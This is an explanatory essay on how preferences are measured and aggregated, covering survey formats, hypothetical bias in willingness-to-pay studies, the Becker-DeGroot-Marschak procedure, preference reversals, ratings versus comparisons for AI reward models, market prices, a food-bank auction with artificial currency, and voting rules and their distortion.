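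On a rating scale, respondents score each item on its own, for example from 1 to 5. Ratings are quick to collect, and they can show that a respondent likes everything on the list or nothing, which best-worst choices cannot. Averaging the scores assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's, and that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. People also tend to rate everything "quite important", which leaves little difference between the items' scores. A full ranking forces a respondent to distinguish between the items, but it doesn't show whether the top two are almost equal or whether she likes either of them. It also assumes that she can keep the whole list in mind. None of these formats records her reasons, which language models can now collect through open-ended interviews.

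### Stated and real payments

People usually say they would pay more for something than they actually do. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects many definitions of this gap, most of which compare hypothetical answers with behaviour when real money is at stake. In a typical experiment, researchers ask some people what they would pay for a product, sell it to others, and divide the average stated payment by the average real one.

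Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 83 ratios of stated to real payments from 28 studies. The mean was 2.60 but the median only 1.35, because a few ratios were very large, the largest about 25. They kept only studies that used the same format for stated and real payments, so differences in format could not cause the gap. The bias grew with the amount stated. In their model, real payments roughly match an average stated value of $10 but are half of a stated value of $32.50.

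In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found that people overstated what they would pay by an average of 21% across 115 comparisons. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons and found a pooled ratio of stated to real payments of 1.79 in studies that reported average payments and 2.37 in studies that reported percentages. Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure is lower partly because they left out public goods such as clean rivers, for which Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence of a larger bias. They also dropped two extreme cases in which stated payments were eight or nine times the real ones. In 16 of their 115 comparisons, people understated what they would pay, so dividing every survey answer by a standard correction factor would often make the answer less accurate.

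The reviews disagree about which format is most accurate. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in choice-based formats, and Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, found the same for choice experiments. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that conjoint analysis and similar methods overstated real payments by about 11% more than direct questions did. The reviews disagree partly because they classify formats differently. Murphy and colleagues count a yes/no question as a choice format, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. In at least 21 of the 30 comparisons that tested conjoint analysis or similar methods, the real payments came from a direct method such as an auction, so the gap reflects both the imaginary money and the change of format.

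Researchers can reduce the bias by warning respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate, a technique called cheap talk. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 67 studies and found that it lowers stated values by about 20% on average. Other researchers stress that the answers will influence a real decision, or ask people afterwards how certain they are and count a yes only if the person is confident. In Penn and Hu's earlier review, these two methods removed 95% and 99% of the bias, respectively. Such figures are probably too optimistic for new surveys. With the certainty method, the researcher has to decide how much confidence is enough, and a cut-off that reproduces real payments in one study may be wrong for the next.

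### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

A more direct remedy is to sell people the item. If the seller charged each buyer what she said it was worth, buyers would understate its value to them. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method that avoids this problem. The buyer names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She has to buy the item at that price if it is no higher than her bid, and can't buy it otherwise.

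Suppose a mug is worth €6 to Ana, and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between €0 and €10.

- If she bids €6, she buys the mug 60% of the time and gains €3 on average when she does, so her expected gain is €1.80.
- If she bids €8, she also buys at prices between €6 and €8. This happens 20% of the time and loses her €1 on average, so her expected gain falls to €1.60.
- If she bids €4, she misses prices between €4 and €6, at which she would have gained €1 on average. Her expected gain is again €1.60.

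Ana's bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so her best bid is what the item is worth to her. A procedure that makes truthful answers the best strategy is called incentive-compatible. But bidding €1 too high or too low costs Ana only 5 cents on average, so she is unlikely to learn the best strategy from her losses.

Many people don't work it out for themselves. In 2014 Timothy Cason and Charles Plott reported an experiment in which people received a card that they could either redeem for $2 or sell through a version of the procedure for sellers. The right asking price was $2 whatever their tastes, but most people named a different price. Many seemed to think that they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale. Anyone who took their answers at face value would wrongly conclude that they valued the card at more or less than $2.

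Studies that let people practise also provide indirect evidence. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio of stated to real payments was about 20% higher when researchers ran mock auctions before taking real bids. People without practice may bid too much even when they have to pay, which would make the usual estimates of hypothetical bias too low. But only about a dozen comparisons involved such practice, and those studies may have differed in other ways.

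### More birds for the same money

Survey respondents can't actually buy a wetland, so environmental economists need ways to check their answers that don't rely on real payments. One check is to ask different people about different quantities and see whether they value the larger quantity more. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group's question involved a hundred times as many birds as another's, but the average answers were about the same.

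Taken literally, the answers imply that once the first birds are safe, the rest are worth almost nothing. Kahneman and others thought it more likely that respondents pictured one bird soaked in oil and named an amount that expressed how they felt about it. Another suggestion is that people pay for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend much on the number of birds. On either account, the amount measures an attitude, so multiplying it by the number of households doesn't give the value of the birds.

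Critics of the survey replied that it also described the birds as a share of the whole population. That share was tiny in every version, so respondents could reasonably have treated the versions as alike. In many other surveys, people offered more for larger quantities, but a survey can pass such a test even if offers rise only slightly when the quantity rises a hundredfold. The dispute mattered outside universities because courts and governments use these surveys to value environmental damage. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a panel of economists advised the US government to prefer the yes/no format and to require tests for scope.

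### When choosing and pricing disagree

Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in 1971 that showed the conflict he describes between choices and prices. They used pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. For example, a 90% chance of €10 could be paired with a 10% chance of €90, as both are worth €9 on average. Many people took the safer bet when they had to choose, but many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot when they had to price each bet.

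A person who does this is vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she will buy or sell the long shot for €12 and the safer bet for €8. A trader can sell her the long shot for €12, exchange it for the safer bet, which she would rather have, and then buy the safer bet back for €8. She is now €4 poorer and has neither bet.

David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that preference reversals did not matter for economics. They suspected causes such as weak incentives and confusion. But the reversals persisted even when they paid people according to their answers and designed the experiment to rule out many other explanations.

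Grether and Plott obtained their prices with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which theorists later found to be less reliable for bets than for mugs. A buyer does best to bid what a mug is truly worth to her, whatever her attitude to risk. With a bet, the random price puts one gamble inside another, and stating the true value is sure to be best only if the person pricing the bet evaluates combined gambles as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. The procedure could therefore have caused the reversals. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a payment scheme without this flaw and still found reversals, which occurred mostly because people overpriced the long shot.

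A common explanation is that people naming a price for a bet start from the prize, which is also an amount of money, and adjust too little for the low chance of winning it. When they choose between bets, they give the chance of winning more weight. People overprice the long shot much more often than the safer bet, so noise can explain the pattern only if pricing errors are lopsided. A researcher who collects only choices, or only prices, will not see the contradiction.

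### Ratings and comparisons of AI outputs

AI developers also ask people what they prefer, usually by having them score each response from a model or say which of two responses is better. Developers then fit a reward model to the answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two formats agree. People rated responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, from 1 to 7, and also compared pairs of the same responses, which they could call equal. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the 500 pairs.

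Most of these conflicts were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of pairs). Ties were likely on the rating scale because about 80% of responses scored 5 or more. The formats favoured opposite responses in only 14% of pairs, though this was a third of the pairs in which both picked a winner. Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the conflict between formats. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority view of three others, counting a pair as half an agreement when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the two formats agree about 63% of the time.

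Their next experiment provides better evidence that the format itself matters. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to new prompts. Human judges then compared the selected responses with those of a reference model. Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparisons model. When the judges gave ratings instead, the ratings model improved the win rate by 5 percentage points and the comparisons model by 4.3, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. A developer's conclusion about which feedback works better could therefore depend on the format of the final test.

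People seem to agree with each other more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts, five for each type of painting, to judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. They turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how often it put two paintings in the same order as the group's ranking. The average was 0.787 for comparisons and 0.694 for ratings. This is partly because the experts used the rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of machine translation, in which annotators agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked the errors in one at a time.

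Comparing the paintings took about 108 hours of expert time, while rating them took 7. The experts also made the comparisons after the ratings, when they already knew the paintings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when both formats had the same number of judgments, but this doesn't show that comparisons yield more per hour of work. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings reached 0.91 in about a fifth of the time, although three experts naturally resemble a panel of five more closely than one does.

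Agreement between people also doesn't prove that a method is accurate, because when two paintings hang side by side, everyone may notice the same obvious difference and give too little weight to the rest. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, therefore let people judge their own results. They had 600 online workers evaluate ten paintings with one to five stars, with any whole number, and by comparing all 45 possible pairs. The workers then saw their three rankings without labels. The ranking from comparisons was preferred by 243 workers, the one from stars by 107 and the one from whole numbers by 98. The star ranking was bound to contain ties, because five ratings can't separate ten paintings. Workers also tended to favour the format they had used last, but comparisons came out ahead in every order.

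Comparisons lack a common scale. They can show that one landscape is better than another, but not whether either is good or how they rank against a figure painting that nobody compared them with. Zhao and colleagues solved this by taking the order from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings. They chose as references a few paintings whose scores the experts nearly agreed on, kept them close to those scores, and used the comparisons to place the other paintings around them. Two statistical methods then produced scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without the reference paintings.

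## What a market price records

A market collects and combines evidence of people's preferences in a single step. Suppose a baker has three cakes left at closing time, and five customers would pay at most €20, €12, €9, €6 and €2 for one. If she asks €5, four people want a cake, so she can raise the price. At €8, only the three who would pay the most still want one, and she can sell to them without anyone having told her what a cake is worth to them.

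The price also reveals little about any one customer. It shows that three people value a cake at €8 or more and two value it at less. If the keenest customer were willing to pay €200 instead of €20, the price would be the same, because it depends on the customers who would change their minds if it moved by a euro or two.

### Why a few numbers can be enough

Economists argued for decades over whether a planning office could run an economy as well as markets do. Hayek (1945) objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no office could gather the necessary knowledge. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are sailing half empty. Statistics can't give a planner such facts, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

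Hayek uses tin to illustrate what prices do. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Users economise and turn to substitutes, whose prices then change too, and hardly any of these people need to know what happened. But somebody has to acquire the knowledge first. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) points out that if prices already reflected everything informed traders knew, nobody could earn back the cost of finding it out. In its model, prices reflect only part of that knowledge.

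Later economists turned Hayek's argument into mathematics by counting the numbers people have to communicate. Suppose K people own some amounts of L goods and want to trade. A referee announces prices and a proposed trade for each person, and each person privately checks whether her trade is the best she can afford. If everyone accepts, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

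Only relative prices matter, so L − 1 numbers describe them. What a person buys must cost as much as what she sells, so L − 1 numbers also describe her trade, and the last person's trade is whatever balances the others. The whole message contains

(L − 1) + (K − 1)(L − 1) = K(L − 1) numbers

For three people and four goods, that is nine. By contrast, no finite list of numbers can describe every preference those people might have.

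Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, proved that no other process can reach efficient outcomes with smaller messages when each person knows only her own situation. Their proof assumes that messages vary with people's circumstances in a suitably continuous way. This rules out packing two numbers into one, for example by interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 to get 0.1324. A tiny error in such a message could completely change its meaning. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, showed that the result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he found most appealing, but not under others.

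Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, added that competitive trading is the only process that needs so few numbers, provided that nobody ends up worse off than she began and some further technical conditions hold. He compared it with a rule that maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities and therefore depends on how strongly they feel. That rule needs at least KL numbers, or twelve in the example, partly because what a person receives need not be worth as much as what she gives up.

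Jordan showed that wealth can sometimes be redistributed without extra information. If everyone exaggerates their taste for one good by the same factor and then trades at the resulting prices, the outcome is still efficient and the messages are no longer than before. But the owners of that good gain, and other people may end up worse off than if they had never traded.

### Goods worth more together

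These results assume that people can divide goods finely and like a mixture of them. Suppose instead that a government is selling two regional radio licences. One broadcaster would pay €10 million for both but nothing for either alone. A second would pay €6 million for either one and has no use for the other. The licences are worth most if the first broadcaster gets both. To stop the second from buying one, each licence must cost at least €6 million, but then the pair costs at least €12 million and the first broadcaster won't buy it. Separate prices for the two licences therefore can't produce the best outcome, but a special price for the pair can. If the government charges €9 million for both or €7 million for one, the first broadcaster buys the pair and the second buys nothing.

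Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that always finds the most valuable allocation must also find prices that support it. These prices may have to cover every combination of items and differ between buyers. L items have 2^L − 1 combinations, so there are 3 for two licences and over a billion for 30. Conveying that many prices takes at least as much communication as fully describing one buyer's preferences, so using prices no longer reduces the communication needed.

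The result holds even if everyone answers honestly, and settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much. Any procedure that guarantees a larger share of the possible value than auctioning all the items as one lot needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

Prices can still reduce communication if the seller knows beforehand that buyers' preferences have a simple form. When items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, a single price per item is enough, and Nisan and Segal show that a procedure can find those prices without enormous communication. Knowing only that each additional item adds less value than the one before isn't enough. With L identical items, finding the exact best allocation requires communicating L numbers, but the communication needed for a close approximation grows only with the logarithm of L.

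### Whose benefit counts

A person with no money can't bid, so her needs have no effect on the price. Among those who do bid, the wealthy affect it more. The price also doesn't reflect the interests of people affected by a trade they take no part in, such as neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke.

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last seat on a flight. Ana would gain 10 units of utility from it, and a dollar is worth 0.1 units to her, so she will pay up to 10/0.1 = $100. Ben would gain 30 units, but he is poor and a dollar is worth 1 unit to him, so he will pay up to $30. The seat goes to Ana, although Ben would gain three times as much from it. The airline can't tell from the bids that Ben would gain more, because someone who would gain 3 units and values a dollar as little as Ana does would also bid $30.

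In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market does maximise a sum of utilities, but a weighted one. Under standard assumptions, including that people gain less from each extra unit they consume, the market outcome maximises

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_K u_K, where w_i = 1 / (utility of an extra dollar to person i)

A shopper keeps buying a good until the utility of one more unit equals its price times the value of a dollar to her. Dividing that utility by the value of a dollar to her gives the price, which is the same for every buyer. Moving a little of the good from one buyer to another therefore can't raise the sum of utilities weighted this way. Ana's weight is 10 and Ben's is 1, so their weighted gains from the seat are 100 and 30, the same as their bids.

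Nobody chooses these weights. They depend on what people owned before they started trading. They can't be used to compare people's welfare, because they cancel out the arbitrary unit of each person's utility. Claiming that Ben would gain more than Ana requires a judgement from outside the market, such as that a dollar matters more to someone who is short of food.

### When total demand is inconsistent

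Economists often have figures only for total sales, and treating the public as one shopper with preferences of its own can mislead them, as the contradictory fruit purchases described earlier show. Those purchases were 2 apples and 4 pears when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, then 4 apples and 2 pears when the prices were reversed.

Two consistent people could together have bought both baskets, even though no single consistent shopper would have. Suppose Ana eats only pears and works in a pear orchard, while Ben eats only apples and works in an apple orchard. When pears are expensive, Ana earns 8 and buys 4 pears, and Ben earns 2 and buys 2 apples. When apples are expensive, Ana earns 2 and buys 2 pears, and Ben earns 8 and buys 4 apples. The contradiction in the totals comes entirely from the change in their incomes. If each had earned 5 both times, the totals would have passed the consistency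 test.

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that consistent individuals can produce almost any pattern of total demand, if there are at least as many people as goods and no price is close to zero. The pattern only has to change continuously with prices, stay the same when all prices double, and balance the value of what people want to buy against the value of what they want to sell.

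Several sets of prices may therefore clear the same market. Raising the price of whatever is scarce, as the baker did, may never lead to any of them, so the small messages that Mount and Reiter counted can confirm the right prices without giving people a way to find them. An economist who fits a single set of preferences to total sales may also produce preferences that nobody holds, a problem that records of individual purchases and incomes avoid. However, the theorem allows any combination of tastes and incomes, so it doesn't show that these problems are common in real markets.

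### A food market with artificial money

Markets give weight to wealth largely because budgets are unequal, so an organisation can reduce that weight by issuing its own money. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States, has done this since 2005. Before then, food banks waited in a queue. The one at the front had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and it lost its place even if it refused. The charity treated every pound of food alike and knew little about the food that food banks obtained elsewhere, which made up three-quarters of their supply. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

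*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the replacement, which Prendergast helped design with other Chicago academics, the charity's staff and eight food bank directors. One director, John Arnold, told him at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The group settled on an artificial currency called shares. Food banks receive shares in proportion to the poverty in their area and can't exchange them for money. They submit sealed bids for truckloads twice a day, and the shares they spend return to the food banks each night, again according to need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares, and any food bank can bid jointly with others for a load. Bids can also be negative, so a food bank can earn up to 2,000 shares by taking a load nobody wants.

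The bids revealed differences the charity hadn't known about. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Produce was cheap because food banks already had so much from local donors that a little more was worth almost nothing to them. A market price reflects the value of a small additional amount, not the value of fruit and vegetables as a whole. The bids probably also understate what food banks would have paid, because winners pay their own bids and so have a reason to bid low. Prendergast had argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, but the others preferred a simpler rule.

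Food banks with plenty of other supplies tended to buy small amounts of expensive food and leave many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the rest. Food banks that favoured cheaper food received 66% more of it than under the queue, and 10% more of the expensive kinds. Prendergast takes these to be the food banks with less from other sources. Arnold became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

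Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimated that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, used individual bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate the auctions and the old system, and estimated that the auctions were as valuable as receiving 32.7% more food under the old system. An earlier version of Altmann's paper put the gain at 17.1%, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. All these estimates also rely on the judgement of the food banks, which choose on behalf of the people who eat the food.

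Prices were responsible for only part of the improvement. Altmann attributes 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how much they want a load, and 48% to offering many loads at once, so they can see what else is available before choosing. A system without prices could also offer many loads at once. Food banks can't bid for combinations of loads in the auctions, so one that wants a truckload of either pasta or rice, but not both, risks winning both if it bids on each.

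The new budgets also didn't make a share equally valuable to every food bank. A food bank with generous local donors gets as many shares as one in an equally poor area without them, so it can still outbid the needier one for cereal. In Altmann's simulations, though, 87.9% of food banks were better off on average than under the queue.

Artificial currencies are rare elsewhere. Prendergast thinks this one worked partly because over a million pounds of food arrive each day and food banks expect to keep taking part for years, so a food bank that finds nothing suitable can save its shares for later. Another obstacle is the effort of working out what everything is worth. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tried to reduce that effort by having a language model convert people's written descriptions of their tastes into utilities.

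### Careful choices and unequal money

The usual argument for learning preferences from markets is that careless buyers lose out by their mistakes and can choose differently next time. The food banks' bids support this argument. Altmann found that after winning a load, a food bank was less likely to bid for similar food over the next few days, even when the price was close to zero. It started bidding again once it had given the food out. He estimates that under the queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept whatever they were offered, because they didn't know when the next offer would come.

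This argument is weaker for things people rarely buy, such as houses, and for things they buy out of habit, as many of the supermarket shoppers in southern China may have done. The penalty for a mistake also varies between buyers, since wasting $20 hurts Ben more than Ana.

Defenders of markets can accept that prices favour the wealthy and still object to interfering with them. Suppose Ben already owns the seat on the flight, which is worth 30 units to him and 10 to Ana. If Ana offers him $60, that money is worth 60 units to him and 6 to her, so both want the sale, and a rule against reselling seats would leave Ben worse off. Economists generalise this point in the second welfare theorem, by which a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome after a suitable redistribution of wealth. These defenders therefore argue that governments should redistribute money rather than interfere with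 prices.

In 2021 Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour studied what to do when such redistribution isn't available, for instance because the authority running a market can't tax incomes. Their planner can't observe how much anyone needs money but can learn something from how people trade. If sellers are poorer than buyers on average, the planner can sometimes raise total utility by taxing each sale and sharing the proceeds equally among the sellers. If some sellers are much poorer than others, those willing to accept a very low price probably need money most. A minimum price can then do more good than harm, even though some sellers will find no buyer. To choose between these policies, the planner has to estimate how much more a dollar matters to a poor seller than to a rich one, and their asking prices don't contain that information.

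## What a ballot records

Unlike a market, an election gives a poor voter the same weight as a rich one. But most ballots don't record how much the outcome matters to each voter, and some also leave out most of her ranking of the candidates. The winner then depends on the rule for counting the information the ballots do record.

### One electorate, three winners

Suppose 100 residents of a town are choosing between a park, a library and a swimming pool, and rank them as follows.

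| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | park | library | pool |
| 35 | pool | library | park |
| 25 | library | pool | park |

On a plurality ballot, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose 100 people vote and a park wins with 40 votes, although the other 60 voters like it least. The ballots show that those 60 voters chose other options, but not that they would rank the park last.

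On an approval ballot, voters tick as many options as they like. If they all tick only their favourite, the park wins again, but if they all tick their top two, the library wins with 100 approvals. The ballot separates the options a voter accepts from the rest, but does not record the order within either group. Voters also decide how acceptable an option must be to get a tick, so two people with identical preferences can hand in different ballots.

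A ranked ballot records the voter's full order of preference but not how strongly they prefer one option to another. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its ballots to the next option ranked on it. The library has the fewest first choices, so it is eliminated, its 25 ballots go to the pool, and the pool beats the park by 60 to 40.

The Borda rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, instead gives each option points for its place on each ballot. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. The park gets 80 points, the pool 95 and the library 125, so the library wins. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) lists Borda among the rules that can require every voter's full ranking.

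*Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, explains that an option's Borda points also count the head-to-head comparisons it wins. The library beats the park on 60 ballots and the pool on 65, so it gets 125 of a possible 200 points, a Borda score of 0.625. The rule treats every step down a ranking as equally large. For the 40 park supporters, this puts the library exactly halfway between the park and the pool, although their ballots contain no evidence that they see it that way.

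The library is also the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Instant-runoff voting eliminated it first because few people ranked it first. The same thing happened in Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022. The ranked ballots show that Nick Begich would have beaten both Mary Peltola and Sarah Palin head to head, but he had the fewest first choices, and Peltola won.

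### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

- Ana: park, library, pool
- Ben: library, pool, park
- Carla: pool, park, library

Ana and Carla prefer the park to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Carla prefer the pool to the park. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is transitive. If the town votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the option that enters last will win, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

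Cycles seem to be rare in real ranked-ballot elections, although one occurred in a 2021 Minneapolis city council race. They can't occur with an odd number of voters if the options lie on a line, such as from left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite point. The middle voter's favourite option then beats each of the others.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that such trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem, in its standard modern form, applies to three or more options and a finite number of voters. It concerns rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group, and it imposes two further conditions:

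- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y. (Luce's rule has a property of the same name, but that one concerns the odds of an individual's choices.)

The only rules that satisfy all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always shares one particular voter's strict preferences, whatever the others want.

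Majority voting fails because its group ranking can be a cycle. The Borda rule, which here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third, violates independence because the group's ranking of A and B can depend on where voters place C. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two voters rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so the group ranks B above A. If the two voters now swap C and A, A gets 8 points and moves ahead of B, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

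It is debatable whether this is a fault. The two voters originally put C between B and A, which could mean they strongly preferred B to A. The Borda rule uses the number of options in between as a rough measure of intensity, and Stanford's chapter shows that the rule satisfies a weaker independence condition that allows those options to count. But the measure depends on which options are on the ballot, so a party can help its candidate by nominating similar candidates to fill the places between her and her rival.

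Majority voting between two options satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. With more options, it works if preferences follow a line as described above. Arrow also assumed that the rule uses only rankings, so adding up people's utilities can avoid the impossibility. This requires utilities that are comparable between people, since Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if the rule uses cardinal utilities without such comparisons. The theorem also doesn't establish how often any rule will fail to meet the conditions.

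### When honesty doesn't pay

The example so far assumes that voters are honest. Under plurality voting, the 25 library supporters could get their second choice instead of their last by voting for the pool, which would then beat the park by 60 to 40. The library would receive no votes in the official count, even though 25 people preferred it.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every rule has this weakness. Their theorem covers rules that choose a single winner from any combination of rankings, without using chance, when at least three options can win. Every such rule except a dictatorship sometimes lets a voter get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

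Changing the ballot format doesn't remove the incentive to vote strategically. Gibbard proved that with at least three possible outcomes, only a dictatorship gives every voter a way of voting that is best whatever the others do. With approval ballots, for example, a voter never gains by leaving out her favourite, but whether she should also tick her second choice depends on who else has a chance of winning.

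The theorem doesn't show that tactical voting is common, or that it is easy for people who don't know how others will vote. It also doesn't show that tactical voting does harm. In the example, tactical voting replaces an option that 60 people like least with one that 40 people like least. Using chance to pick the winner can also remove the reason to vote tactically. If officials draw one ballot at random and elect the first choice on it, every voter does best to name her true favourite.

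### The cost of leaving out intensity

Neither theorem measures how much worse the winner can be than the best option. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the distortion ratio for that purpose, as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, recount. Suppose 51 voters value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while 49 voters value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins by 51 votes to 49. The average utilities are

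A: 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26

B: 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.74

B gives people about 2.8 times as much utility as the winner. The ratio approaches 3 as the majority shrinks and its members become more indifferent, but with two options it never exceeds 3.

Electing B on those ballots would not be safer. The same 51 to 49 split could come from 51 people who care only about A and 49 who slightly prefer B, and the ratio for electing B would then be 3.0. A coin toss between A and B would give people 0.5 on average in both cases, for a ratio of about 1.5.

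These examples assume unit-sum normalisation, which means that each voter's utilities add up to 1, so every voter has the same total at stake. Some such assumption is necessary because rankings don't put different people's utilities on a common scale (Shah 2026, *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*). Without one, a single voter could have a million times as much at stake as everyone else together, and no rule could then guarantee any ratio.

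### How the ratio grows with the number of options

With m options, at least 1/m of voters have the plurality winner as their favourite, and each voter's favourite gives them a utility of at least 1/m. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so the best option's average utility is at most m² times the winner's, or 100 times with ten options.

No deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) can do fundamentally better, even with full rankings. Suppose there are ten options, and eight of them are each the favourite of an eighth of the voters. The supporters of four of these favourites all rank the ninth option second, and the supporters of the other four rank the tenth second. If the rule elects one of the eight favourites, its supporters may be almost indifferent between the ten options, valuing each at about 0.1, while everyone else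 gets nothing from the winner. Its average utility is then about 0.0125. Whichever of the ninth and tenth options the winner's supporters didn't rank second is still the second choice of half the voters. If those voters value it as much as their favourite, at 0.5, its average utility is about 0.25, or 20 times the winner's. Electing the ninth or tenth option could be even worse, since voters may care only about their favourites.

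Under the Borda rule, there is no upper limit on how much worse the winner can be than the best option. Suppose three voters have the rankings A-B-C-D, C-B-D-A and D-B-A-C. B wins with 6 points to 4 for each of the others. B is worth nothing to anyone if each voter cares only about her first choice, but it is by far the best option if each cares only about her top two and likes them equally.

Rules that use chance can reduce the growth to about the square root of m. Anshelevich and colleagues describe one that half the time picks among all options with equal probability. The rest of the time, it picks each option with a probability proportional to its points, where first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on. This rule comes within a logarithmic factor of the square root, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) presents one without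 that factor.

To see why a lottery can't do much better, suppose there are 100 options and ten of them are each the favourite of a tenth of the voters. At least one of the ten has no more than a 10% chance of winning. Its supporters may care only about that option, while all other voters are indifferent between the 100 options. Averaged over all voters, that option is then worth 0.109 and every other option 0.009. The lottery gives at most 0.019 on average, so the best option is worth at least 5.7 times as much as the lottery.

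These are worst cases over every possible set of ballots, and actual ballots may allow a better guarantee. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast method for finding the lottery with the lowest worst-case ratio for a given set of rankings. The method relies on the paper's proof that the worst case always has a simple form, in which each voter likes her top few options equally and gets nothing from the rest. The paper also calculates exact ratios for a family of randomised rules with up to five options. These ratios were much better than the general bounds suggested, and the rules with the best ratios were not the ones with the best bounds.

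### When utilities are distances

The guarantees improve greatly if voters and options are points in a space, such as a map of political opinions, and each voter wants a winner close to her. The ratio is then the voters' average distance to the winner divided by their average distance to the best option.

Suppose at least half the voters prefer W to O, and the distance between the two is D. A voter who prefers W must be at least D/2 from O, or she would be closer to O than to W. The average distance to O is therefore at least D/4. Electing W instead of O adds no distance for the voters who prefer W and at most D for the others, who make up at most half. The average distance rises by at most D/2, which is at most twice the average distance to O. So the average distance to W is at most three times the average distance to O, however many other options there are.

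A Condorcet winner beats every rival by a majority, so its ratio is at most 3. Cycles make the problem harder, but in 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a deterministic rule that guarantees a ratio of at most 3, the best possible for such a rule.

Drawing one ballot at random has an expected ratio just under 3. More elaborate lotteries do better. Shah lowered the guarantee to 2.1441, using proofs that he obtained with the language model GPT-5.6-Sol and then verified. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) cites a further improvement to 2.13713. No rule based on rankings can guarantee less than about 2.1126, so any further improvement must be small.

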